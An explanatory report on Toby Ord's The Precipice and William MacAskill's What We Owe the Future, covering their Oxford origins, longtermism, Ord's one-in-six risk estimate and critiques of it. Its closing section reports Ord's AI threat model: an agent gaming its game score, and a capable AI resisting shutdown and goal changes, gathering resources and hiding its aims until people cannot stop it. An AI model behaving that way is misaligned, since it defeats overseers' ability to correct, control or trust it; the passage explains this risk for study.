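# The Precipice and What We Owe the Future: two longtermist books by Oxford philosophers and their reception, 2020–2022

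## What are the two books, and where did their ideas come from?

In March 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, a book for general readers about how humanity could lose its whole future. In August 2022 another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, published *What We Owe the Future*, also for general readers. It has the broader theme that people who will live thousands or millions of years from now matter morally as much as people alive today, and that the present generation can help them. The two authors had worked together for years, and their books share much of their philosophy, though less institutional history than readers might assume.

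Bloomsbury published *The Precipice* in Britain on 5 March 2020, and Hachette published it in the United States on 24 March, as much of the world was going into lockdown. Ord examines the threats one at a time (asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence) and estimates the total risk for the coming century at one in six. Basic Books published *What We Owe the Future* in the United States on 16 August 2022, and Oneworld published it in Britain the next month with the subtitle *A Million-Year View*. MacAskill also covers extinction, but asks as well how societies come by their values, whether one set of values could become more or less permanent, and whether it is good to bring happy people into existence.

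### Two authors, two institutes

Ord, an Australian, wrote The Precipice as a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Bostrom gathered philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to work on large questions about civilisation, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. Ord and Bostrom were publishing together by 2006. The institute closed in April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy had for some years stopped it from hiring or raising money.

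MacAskill, a Scot, was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford. He did his research mainly at the Global Priorities Institute, a separate Oxford centre for academic work on how to do the most good with limited means, but he collaborated closely with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He, Bostrom and Ord all helped write a report on unprecedented technological risks that FHI issued in 2014. He also wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with Ord and Krister Bykvist. FHI includes that book and *The Precipice* in its list of FHI books, but not *What We Owe the Future*. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity MacAskill co-founded, ran a policy project jointly with FHI, and from 2021 the two organisations had offices in the same converted school. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report (Sandberg, 2024), mentions MacAskill as a co-author and as a founder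 of effective altruism, but never as the holder of a post at FHI.

Effective altruism is a movement and research field that tries to find and do what helps others most. Ord and MacAskill built it up in Oxford, at first mostly around global poverty. Sandberg recounts that Ord showed in an early paper that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who chooses carelessly can lose 99 per cent of the good the money might have done. Concern for the distant future follows fairly easily if one compares all the options by how much good one would expect from each, and accepts the answer even when it seems odd.

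### The terms, and a small sum

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a permanent collapse or dystopia. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe, or the probability of one. Because the loss must be permanent, a plague that killed nine people in ten would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt, while a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if nobody died when it was established.

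Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is the most important one. Someone can hold the weaker view and still give most of their money to malaria nets, which is hard to reconcile with the strong view. MacAskill uses the weaker definition in *What We Owe the Future* and defends the strong view in academic work.

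Both views rely on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, explain it with a lottery ticket that has a 1 per cent chance of winning £300, and so an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. They then apply the same calculation to the number of future people. The Earth should stay habitable for a billion years, or ten million centuries. If ten billion people lived in each century, that would make 10<sup>17</sup> people. If humanity has only a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting that long, the expected number of future people is 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion.

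With a number like that, even very small reductions in risk look cost-effective. Greaves and colleagues use an older estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would reduce the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. One two-millionth of 100 trillion lives is 50 million, which works out at $400 per life. The best charities that work on present-day human needs save roughly one life for every £2,500. But the comparison depends on the 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, and nobody has data on that. If the chance is one in a million instead, and shorter futures are left out, the cost rises to $400,000 per life. The comparison also counts people who never come to exist as lives lost, which some moral philosophers refuse to do.

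### Parfit on extinction and the present period

The oldest of the main ideas borrowed in the two books comes from Derek Parfit, a philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, so killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent nearly all the history that civilisation could have.

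Parfit also supplied the idea that the present is a special time. In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", when new powers let people determine what comes after them. Ord calls much the same period the Precipice. He dates its start to the first atomic test in 1945 and expects it to last a few centuries at most, because by then humanity will have either learned restraint or suffered a catastrophe. MacAskill also argues that few generations will ever have as much influence over the future as this one.

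### Bostrom's three papers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the category its name. The paper defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of this definition is Bostrom's addition to Parfit. Bostrom divided the risks into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, while "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers" are ways for intelligent life to continue but lose most of what it could have had. Ord's definition, which concerns the loss of potential and not just extinction, comes directly from Bostrom's. Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the paper appeared, three years before FHI was founded.

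"Astronomical Waste", which Bostrom published in 2003, supplied the argument for putting safety ahead of speed. If more happy lives are better, then every year in which humanity fails to settle the reachable universe wastes an enormous amount of possible value. Bostrom concluded that preventing an existential catastrophe matters far more than hurrying, because a delay loses only part of the future while a catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the usable future is a billion years long and equally valuable throughout. A delay of ten million years then loses 1 per cent of it, so raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is worth at least ten million years of waiting. The argument assumes that value adds up in this way.

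By the time Bostrom published *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), FHI was eight years old and this kind of argument was typical of its work. Bostrom quotes Parfit's three outcomes at length, then calculates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years comes to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is therefore worth a hundred million lives, even without counting any settlement of space. From this he derives "maxipok", which he calls a rule of thumb at best. It says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also reports that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk for the century at 10 to 20 per cent, a range that includes Ord's one in six, though they relied largely on subjective judgement.

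### Beckstead's thesis

The other main source is a doctoral thesis from Rutgers University in New Jersey, Nick Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some present actions would also shift the path our descendants take, by amounts that are not ridiculously small. Beckstead concludes that what matters most, judged by consequences for the world as a whole, is doing what is best for that path. This is essentially strong longtermism, though the thesis doesn't use the term. Beckstead became a research fellow at FHI shortly after finishing the thesis, but already had connections to Oxford while writing it. In the acknowledgements, Beckstead thanks Bostrom for early feedback on the project, Ord and Parfit for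 comments, and MacAskill for reading every chapter.

Much of the thesis defends the assumption that a good period of history is worth the same however many good periods came before it. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Beckstead explained the hypothetical case he found most persuasive. World leaders have decided to build an asteroid defence, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was created by an earlier people, very numerous and very happy, in an unreachable part of spacetime. If extra flourishing counts for less once there has been a lot of it, the leaders should now care less about the asteroid. That seems absurd, which Beckstead takes as evidence that further flourishing does not lose value. He also defends the view that creating people with good lives is good in itself. A strict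 version of the opposite view would defeat the whole argument, but it implies that extinction hardly matters except for its effect on people already alive.

Beckstead told Muehlhauser that he could have done more to defend one core empirical claim, that humans could have an extremely large impact on the distant future. He feared philosophers would complain that such a defence "isn't philosophy". *The Precipice* provides much of that defence, since so much of it is about physics, biology and history.

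Beckstead's thesis concludes that we should aim for a better trajectory for civilisation, of which avoiding existential catastrophe is only one part. Similarly, MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that one can help the future by making sure there is one, or by making it better while it lasts. He has since leaned further towards the latter, while Ord stays closer to Bostrom. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that making good futures even better may be the top near-term priority.

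### The word "longtermism"

Until 2017, people who held these views had no good name for them and tended to say they were interested in "x-risk reduction". Ord, who was then working on *The Precipice*, wanted a better term, so he and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith started discussions about terminology. MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017. The Conversation's *Longtermism* credits MacAskill alone, while *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, says that Ord and MacAskill adopted the word together for a view that many people around FHI already held. Both accounts are roughly right, since MacAskill proposed the word in discussions prompted by Ord's book.

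MacAskill originally defined longtermism as the view that effects on the very long run are the most important determinant of the value of present actions, which is now called strong longtermism. In 2019 he argued for using the plain word for a milder claim. He said openly that he expected the milder claim to win wide support and the strong one to meet a lot of resistance. He pointed out that environmentalists say the environment is important, not that it is always the most important thing. By late 2021 he had settled on the wording "a key moral priority" for *What We Owe the Future*, so the book presents a version of the idea that he chose partly for its appeal.

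Work on the strong version continued at the Global Priorities Institute. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at the institute, name Bostrom's 2003 paper and Beckstead's thesis as precedents. They present their own argument as more rigorous and as working on a much broader set of moral and empirical views than the total utilitarianism Bostrom had assumed.

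### How much of this was FHI's?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says on its website that it was involved in the early development of ideas including existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism. On the same page, it labels Bostrom's 2002 and 2003 papers "pre-FHI". Both statements can be true because Bostrom brought the concept of existential risk with him and then built the institute around it. The founding ideas of *The Precipice* are nevertheless older than the institute, where Ord wrote the book. Effective altruism was also based elsewhere in Oxford.

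FHI mostly contributed the research that turned the concept of existential risk into a field of study. In 2015 Ord and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt redefined existential risk in terms of the expected value of the future. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes, which strengthened the case that the larger dangers are man-made.

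The institute also moved AI up the list. Bostrom's 2002 paper already has an entry for "badly programmed superintelligence", with the example of a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. In Bostrom's rough order of likelihood, it came fourth among the sudden extinctions, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we live in without knowing it. Ord puts AI first. According to Sandberg, Bostrom began a general book on existential risk in 2009, but the AI chapter kept growing and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. AI safety became one of FHI's main subjects. *The Precipice* is more or less the general book that Bostrom had set out to write.

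That gives some support to Sandberg's view that FHI's work on existential risk "can be said to have culminated" in *The Precipice*. Sandberg was at FHI for most of its life, published papers with Ord and gave a speech at the book's launch, and he warns in the preamble to his report that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". He also calls *The Precipice* the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience, which is true if the term covers the whole range of risks under Bostrom's definition. But Jonathan Schell had reached a large public in 1982 with *The Fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear war and human extinction, two years before Parfit's three outcomes appeared in print.

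## How did Ord arrive at a one in six chance of existential catastrophe?

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes human history as a series of jumps in power. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and let people live together in thousands, then millions. Modern science took off about 400 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution followed. Life got much better on average, especially in the last two centuries. Then, on 16 July 1945, American scientists tested the first atomic bomb. Some of them had worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, and The Irish Times recounts that James Conant, the president of Harvard, briefly thought it had when he saw the fireball. Ord believes that since that day, the threats people pose to themselves have exceeded all the threats from nature. He thinks humanity's wisdom has grown only falteringly, if at all.

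His main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. An American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine had been out of radio contact for days, and its captain, who thought war might already have begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, the two officers' agreement would have been enough, but B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The Americans also didn't know that the Soviets had 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba, more than 90 of them meant for use against an invasion fleet. President Kennedy later put the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and even, and Ord puts it at 10 to 50 per cent. He adds that a nuclear war would probably not have finished humanity,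 so the chance of an existential catastrophe was lower.

Ord guesses that the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse was about one in a hundred over the twentieth century. He puts existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and he expects it to keep rising if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. At a steady one in six per century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten centuries is 16 per cent, and for twenty it is under 3 per cent. That is why he expects the dangerous period to last only a few centuries.

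Ord concludes from this that humanity should first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low. After that it can take as long as it likes over a "Long Reflection" about what sort of future would be best. "This is the task of our time. The rest can wait," he writes, in a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice* quotes and then disputes. He thinks humanity will probably avoid existential catastrophe, and gives an even chance that it will both avoid every such catastrophe and achieve something close to the best future open to it.

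### Five reasons to care

Ord gives five moral grounds for making this a priority, and only one of them requires counting future people.

The first reason concerns people alive now, who could suffer and die in a catastrophe. The second is the familiar longtermist concern for the trillions of people who might otherwise live good lives, and for the art and knowledge they might produce. The third is that earlier generations made great sacrifices to build what we have, and since we can't repay them, we may owe it to them to pass it on. The fourth depends on viewing humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices. Humanity may be acting imprudently, like a person who gambles away a whole life for a short-term gain. The fifth is that we may be the only rational beings in the universe, in which case something unique would disappear with us.

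The first ground is stronger than its modest presentation suggests, if one accepts Ord's number. About seven billion people were alive when he wrote, so a one in six chance of killing them all would mean more than a billion deaths in expectation. That estimate is too high, because some of the catastrophes on his list wouldn't kill everyone and others would come after most of today's people had died anyway. But even a tenth of it would justify a great deal of effort without any appeal to the distant future.

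The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the five grounds add up to agreement among moral theories. Many philosophers hold that creating a happy person isn't good in itself, while creating a miserable one is bad. On that view, a long future full of mostly happy people would still contain a vast number of miserable ones, whose suffering the happy lives wouldn't offset, so a peaceful extinction might even be preferable. Ord replies that nobody can be sure this view is right, so it is better to keep the options open and let people choose extinction later if they become convinced. The reviewer answers that survival can close off options too, since humanity might become trapped in a permanent dystopia. A wider range of moral views therefore supports preventing permanent dystopia than supports preventing extinction. This difference affects how to use Ord's figures, because they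 combine the two risks.

### What survival reveals about natural risk

Ord's case is firmest on natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for around 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, under threat from asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars. If those dangers had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 centuries would be 0.99<sup>2,000</sup>, or about two in a billion. "The risk can't be that high from natural risks," Ord told AlterNet in *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020).

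If the risk of extinction were one in 2,000 per century, a species would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting as long as ours has, so our survival alone can't rule out that figure. At one in 10,000, the chance would be 82 per cent. In a 2019 paper, Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall used only the 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* and found that the annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 100,000, or about one in 1,000 per century. The longer record of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the probable limit at least tenfold.

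Humans can only look back on a past in which humans survived, so other species make a useful check on estimates of natural extinction risk. Mammal species typically last about a million years, according to Ord, and *Homo erectus* lasted almost two million. One extinction per million years is equivalent to a one in 10,000 chance per century, which matches Ord's estimate of all natural risk over the next hundred years.

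For particular dangers, scientific evidence can give better estimates than the record. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* reports that astronomers have probably found every asteroid more than ten kilometres across that could threaten the Earth, and that none of them will hit it this century. Astronomers put the chance of a stellar explosion close enough to destroy 30 per cent of the ozone layer at about one in five million.

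Ord acknowledges that the argument works better for extinction than for an unrecoverable collapse, since there was no civilisation to collapse for most of those 2,000 centuries. He also acknowledges that it applies awkwardly to natural pandemics, because germs spread differently now that people fly between crowded cities, and medicine has improved. He therefore puts these pandemics in his chapter on future risks.

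The method fails almost completely for human-made risks. When Ord's book came out, nuclear weapons had existed for 75 years. If they had carried a one in six risk of catastrophe per century, the chance of getting through those years unharmed would have been 87 per cent. At one in two per century, it would still have been about 59 per cent. So 75 years without a catastrophe would be no great surprise even if the risk were enormous. Engineered pathogens and machines cleverer than people, which may arrive during the coming century, had no record at all in 2020. Ord had to estimate these risks by judgement, and they contribute nearly all of his total.

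### The estimates

Ord lists his estimates in Table 6.1 of *The Precipice*. Each is the chance of an existential catastrophe from one source of risk within the next hundred years. Aird, a researcher who built a public database of existential risk estimates, records all of them (Aird, 2020).

| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
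| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-made) risks | about 1 in 30 |
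| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **about 1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **about 1 in 6** |

"Other anthropogenic risks" is a mixed bag: permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments, microbes brought back from other planets, and aliens.

Ord estimated the existential risk from nuclear war by multiplying two guesses. He gave a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century and a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, which gives a risk of one in a thousand. He said he had expected a higher number before he did the research. For AI, he also multiplied two guesses, a one in two chance that machines surpass people this century and a one in five chance that people then lose control of their future.

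Ord warned readers not to take the numbers as completely objective. He meant them to be roughly the right size, and thought that any of them might well be three times too high or too low. They cover only direct effects, so some dangers matter more than the table suggests. War between great powers has no row, for example, but Ord thought about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if one could be sure that no such war would happen in the next hundred years.

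In his table, Ord assumes that people will come to recognise these dangers and make serious efforts against them. If everyone carried on as before, he would put the total risk at about one in three rather than one in six. With a really good response, he thinks it could fall well below one in six.

### From the table to one in six

Adding up the separate risks gives 19 per cent, a little over one in six. But addition counts some futures twice, because a world that an engineered pandemic has destroyed can't also lose its future to AI. A better method is to multiply the chances of escaping each danger, treating the dangers for now as independent.

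1. Escaping unaligned AI has a chance of 0.9.
2. Escaping engineered pandemics as well lowers that to 0.9 × 29/30, or 0.87.
3. Escaping the unforeseen risks lowers it to 0.87 × 29/30, or 0.841.
4. Escaping the "other" human-made risks lowers it to 0.841 × 0.98, or 0.824.
5. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, at one in 1,000 each, lower it to just under 0.822.
6. Natural pandemics and all the remaining natural risks leave it at about 0.8215.

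The total risk is therefore about 17.8 per cent, or roughly one in six. It would be slightly lower if the risks were positively correlated, for example if societies that were careless about pathogens also tended to be careless about AI.

Most of the rows in Ord's table barely affect the total. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics, asteroids, volcanoes and stars together add about a quarter of one percentage point. AI accounts for more than half of the total, and without it the risk would be about one in eleven. The "unforeseen" and "other" rows together add more risk than engineered pandemics, though the "unforeseen" row is by definition a guess about things nobody has thought of.

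Ord's own margin of error also makes a large difference to the total, which would be about one in sixteen if every figure were three times too high and nearly one in two if every figure were three times too low.

The total also covers catastrophes that would leave billions of people alive in a world they could never repair, though people often mistake it for the chance of human extinction. A 2023 article on the science site Phys.org, for example, is headlined *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*.

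### How far to trust the number

Ord expected people to object to putting probabilities on existential catastrophes, and he answers them in the first chapter. He argues that words are worse, because "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent. With a number, other people can at least see where they disagree.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum a few weeks after *The Precipice* appeared, Aird admired the book but thought its margin of error too small. His lighthearted first reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!" He thought that even after years of research, one might reasonably be unsure how many zeros to put in some of these figures. A commenter suggested that Ord had rounded to the nearest power of ten, which allows an error of about a factor of three in either direction. That explanation fits the figure of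 one in 1,000 well enough, but not those of one in 30 or one in 50, which are among the estimates that matter.

Some of Ord's estimates surprised Aird. Ord rated other environmental damage, such as species loss or resource exhaustion, as dangerous as nuclear war and ten times as dangerous as natural pandemics, which Aird suspected was wrong. Ord also rated unforeseen risks about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Aird couldn't tell what the AI estimate covered. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse of AI and a gradual shift of power to machines. If the one in ten estimate leaves those out, the real total should be higher.

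Another commenter thought Ord's figures were too high. He suggested that if engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies each had a 3 per cent chance of ending humanity's future, we should much more often see smaller disasters of the same kinds that kill a tenth of the population. Wars and natural plagues follow that pattern, with many small ones for each big one. Others replied that weapons nobody can build yet could not have killed anyone, and that some dangers have no small version. An AI able and willing to kill a tenth of humanity, for example, could probably kill the rest. These replies are good reasons to keep an open mind, but they don't support 3 per cent in particular.

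Other people's estimates vary widely. Aird's database includes a poll that Ord's own institute ran at a 2008 conference in Oxford. Participants' median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of extinction before 2100, which comes closest to Ord's total. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 1 per cent and a mean of 8 per cent. MacAskill, asked around the time Ord's book came out, put existential risk this century at about 1 per cent. Estimates differ more for single dangers. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put the risk from biological war and terrorism at about two in a million per year, or roughly one in 5,000 per century, against Ord's one in 30 for engineered pandemics. Aird warns that many of the estimators had talked or seen each other's numbers, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

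The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes much of the spread in estimates to differences in method. With so little hard evidence, two people could read the same research and reach very different figures. Someone who starts out sceptical and waits for proof could end up at one in 1,000, while someone who starts from a general impression of the dangers could end up at one in six.

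Torres (2022), a philosopher who has become one of the movement's fiercest opponents, is harsher and thinks the number was a sales device. In *Selling "longtermism"*, an essay for Salon, Torres writes that Ord "basically just pulled it out of a hat". Torres suggests that Ord chose the odds of Russian roulette because they are easy to remember, and alarming enough to attract governments and billionaires without making the situation look hopeless. The futurist Bruce Tonn, whom Torres cites as a contrast, put the chance of human extinction at perhaps one in tens of millions to tens of billions, and Torres argues that the Future of Humanity Institute would have struggled to raise money with odds like those.

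Torres is right that the largest estimates rest on judgement and that one in six is a convenient number. But that convenience is Torres's only evidence that Ord invented the number for effect. Ord published the individual estimates, and they combine to about one in six. He also lowered his nuclear estimate while researching the book and gave climate change only one in 1,000, which someone trying to frighten donors would be unlikely to do. Similar totals had circulated among Oxford researchers for more than a decade. This makes invention less likely, though a small group of people may have persuaded one another to accept a high number. Tonn's figure, moreover, is for extinction alone.

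### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that if Ord is right about the risk, that can be a reason to spend less on reducing it, though most readers would conclude the opposite. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he accepts the longtermists' moral assumptions, including that more happy lives are better, and uses arithmetic to dispute their conclusion. His basic model comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

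Suppose every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. Humanity gets a century's value only if it survives that century, so the first century has an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*), the second *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The infinite series adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of one in six, the expected value of the future is 5*v*, or five centuries' worth, even if the Earth stays habitable for billions of years. At a risk of one in 1,000, it would be 999 centuries' worth.

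Suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all later centuries, or *v*/*r* in total. Multiplying the two gives a gain of *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Eliminating this century's risk would therefore gain one century's worth of value, and cutting it by 10 per cent would gain a tenth of that, whether the risk is one in six or lower.

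A cut of a given absolute size is worth less when the risk is high. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2 per cent, but only 0.06*v* when it is one in six. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley calculated that a $20 billion asteroid defence system would cost $400 per life. If every century holds ten billion people and faces a one in six risk, the same system costs about $670,000 per life.

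*High risk, low reward* tests several assumptions that might restore the astronomical values. One is that each century is better than the last, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times this one. At a 20 per cent risk per century, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.5*v*, or 4.5*v* if value grows with the square of time. Another is that an action today reduces risk by a tenth in every century for ever. At the same 20 per cent risk, this is worth only five-ninths of a century, because humanity would still be very unlikely to survive long enough for the value to become astronomical.

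In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a related effect, in which a greater threat of extinction makes people care less about the future, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but that doesn't help if everybody dies at once.

### Will the danger pass?

The solution is to deny that the risk stays the same. If it is high now but will fall to a very low level once humanity gets through the next few centuries, then surviving this century makes an enormous future possible. This is the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Ord plainly relies on it, and he opens his first chapter with the Sagan passage.

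How much it helps depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards. Thorstad calculated the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, assuming a 20 per cent risk in each century of the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
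| 1 in 1,000 | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The values are large only if a short period of danger is followed by a risk of one in 1,000 or less in every later century; a drop to one in 100 is far from enough. The bottom row assumes a risk of one in 10,000, which is Ord's estimate for natural risk alone, so human-made risk would have to vanish almost completely unless humanity gained new protection against natural risks.

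Ord expects this because he thinks humanity can mature. He compares it to an adolescent that could acquire prudence, patience and unity, and build institutions that reflect these qualities. Thorstad finds this explanation inadequate. Several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, he argues, so uniting all nations would multiply the number of people one of their governments cares about by at most twenty. That might lead it to take existential risk up to twenty times more seriously, which would be welcome but well short of what the argument needs.

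Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic defence in 2020. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose from a catastrophe, so a sensible society should shift more and more of its workers and scientists into safety. In his model, risk first rises with growth and then falls exponentially towards zero, much as some economists think pollution rises and falls as countries get rich. *High risk, low reward* calls this one of the best arguments available but raises two doubts. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks in Ord's table come from technology. Even safety research can be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Second, the result assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but longtermists themselves complain that governments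 badly neglect these risks.

Settling other planets, which Sagan favoured, is a third possibility. It would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but those risks make up very little of Ord's total. A superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth could probably take over a Martian colony too.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth defence, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. Given Ord's table, it may be the most important defence. Ord's AI estimate concerns the arrival of machines more capable than people. If that happens only once and goes well, more than half of the one in six risk would not recur, and the machines might help reduce the rest. But the remaining risks come to about one in eleven per century, which is still far too high for the long future to count for much, so the defence would work only if AI also lowered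 those risks.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), a working paper, called the hypothesis "probably false", while the published version finds the arguments for it inconclusive. The difference matters because Ord doesn't need the hypothesis to be probable. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that two dangerous centuries will give way to a risk of one in 10,000. A 10 per cent cut in risk is then worth 1.6*v*, sixteen times what it is worth if the risk never changes. The figure grows without limit as that final risk approaches zero. The case for overwhelming importance can therefore survive, but it then depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit, and many people who accept expected value in ordinary life are reluctant to rely on it in such cases.

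Even in the pessimistic version of the calculation, reducing existential risk has considerable value. If a century holds ten billion lives, removing 1 per cent of this century's risk is worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable, and has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

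## Where does Ord's one in ten for AI come from, and has it held up?

Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI makes up more than half of his overall one in six. The forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces all thirteen pages of his argument for it from *The Precipice*. Ord called the argument "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

### The argument in the book

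Ord starts from what learning systems could already do. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from scratch and reached grandmaster level in four hours. The same algorithm far surpassed every human Go player within eight hours. An earlier program had learned to play dozens of Atari video games from only the score and the pixels on the screen. The generality of these methods impressed Ord most.

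To estimate when AGI might arrive, Ord turned to a 2016 survey of more than 300 leading machine learning researchers. On average they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10 per cent chance of it by 2025. Ord admits in a footnote that the answer was unstable. When the surveyors asked some researchers about all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50 per cent date moved to 2138. He uses the survey only to show that experts find AGI plausible and think it more likely than not within a century, though the 2138 date doesn't quite support the second claim.

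Ord argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees, decide their own future because of their mental abilities. If we build something more intelligent than ourselves, we should expect to lose that position unless we have a very good plan for keeping it. The plan might be to build machines that always obey us, or machines with the same goals as ours. The few people working on such plans find them much harder than they expected.

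One difficulty is giving a machine the right goal. In reinforcement learning, which Ord took to be a leading route to AGI, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Programmers can write the rule for the reward themselves or have the program infer one from watching people. Ord thinks human values are too complex to write down and that nobody is close to inferring them from behaviour. People also disagree about values, and he thinks any near-term attempt to copy them into a machine would be flawed.

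In a later interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord described a real program playing an Atari game, which found that crossing the edge of the screen brought up a new map. It hopped back and forth until a prize appeared close by, grabbed it and started hopping again, which earned more points per minute than playing properly. This hardly matters in a game, but a system that can change the world could do great damage if its goal is slightly wrong. Ord also expects some developers to care more about profits or winning wars than about getting the goal right.

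Ord thinks a sufficiently capable AI system would resist being switched off, even if it felt no fear or urge to live. A system that is off collects no more reward, and staying on helps with almost any goal. The system would also resist anyone who tried to change its goal, because the change would lead to less of what it now counts as reward. More computers, money and helpers would be useful to it too. Since people would try to stop it, it would do best to hide its aims until they no longer could.

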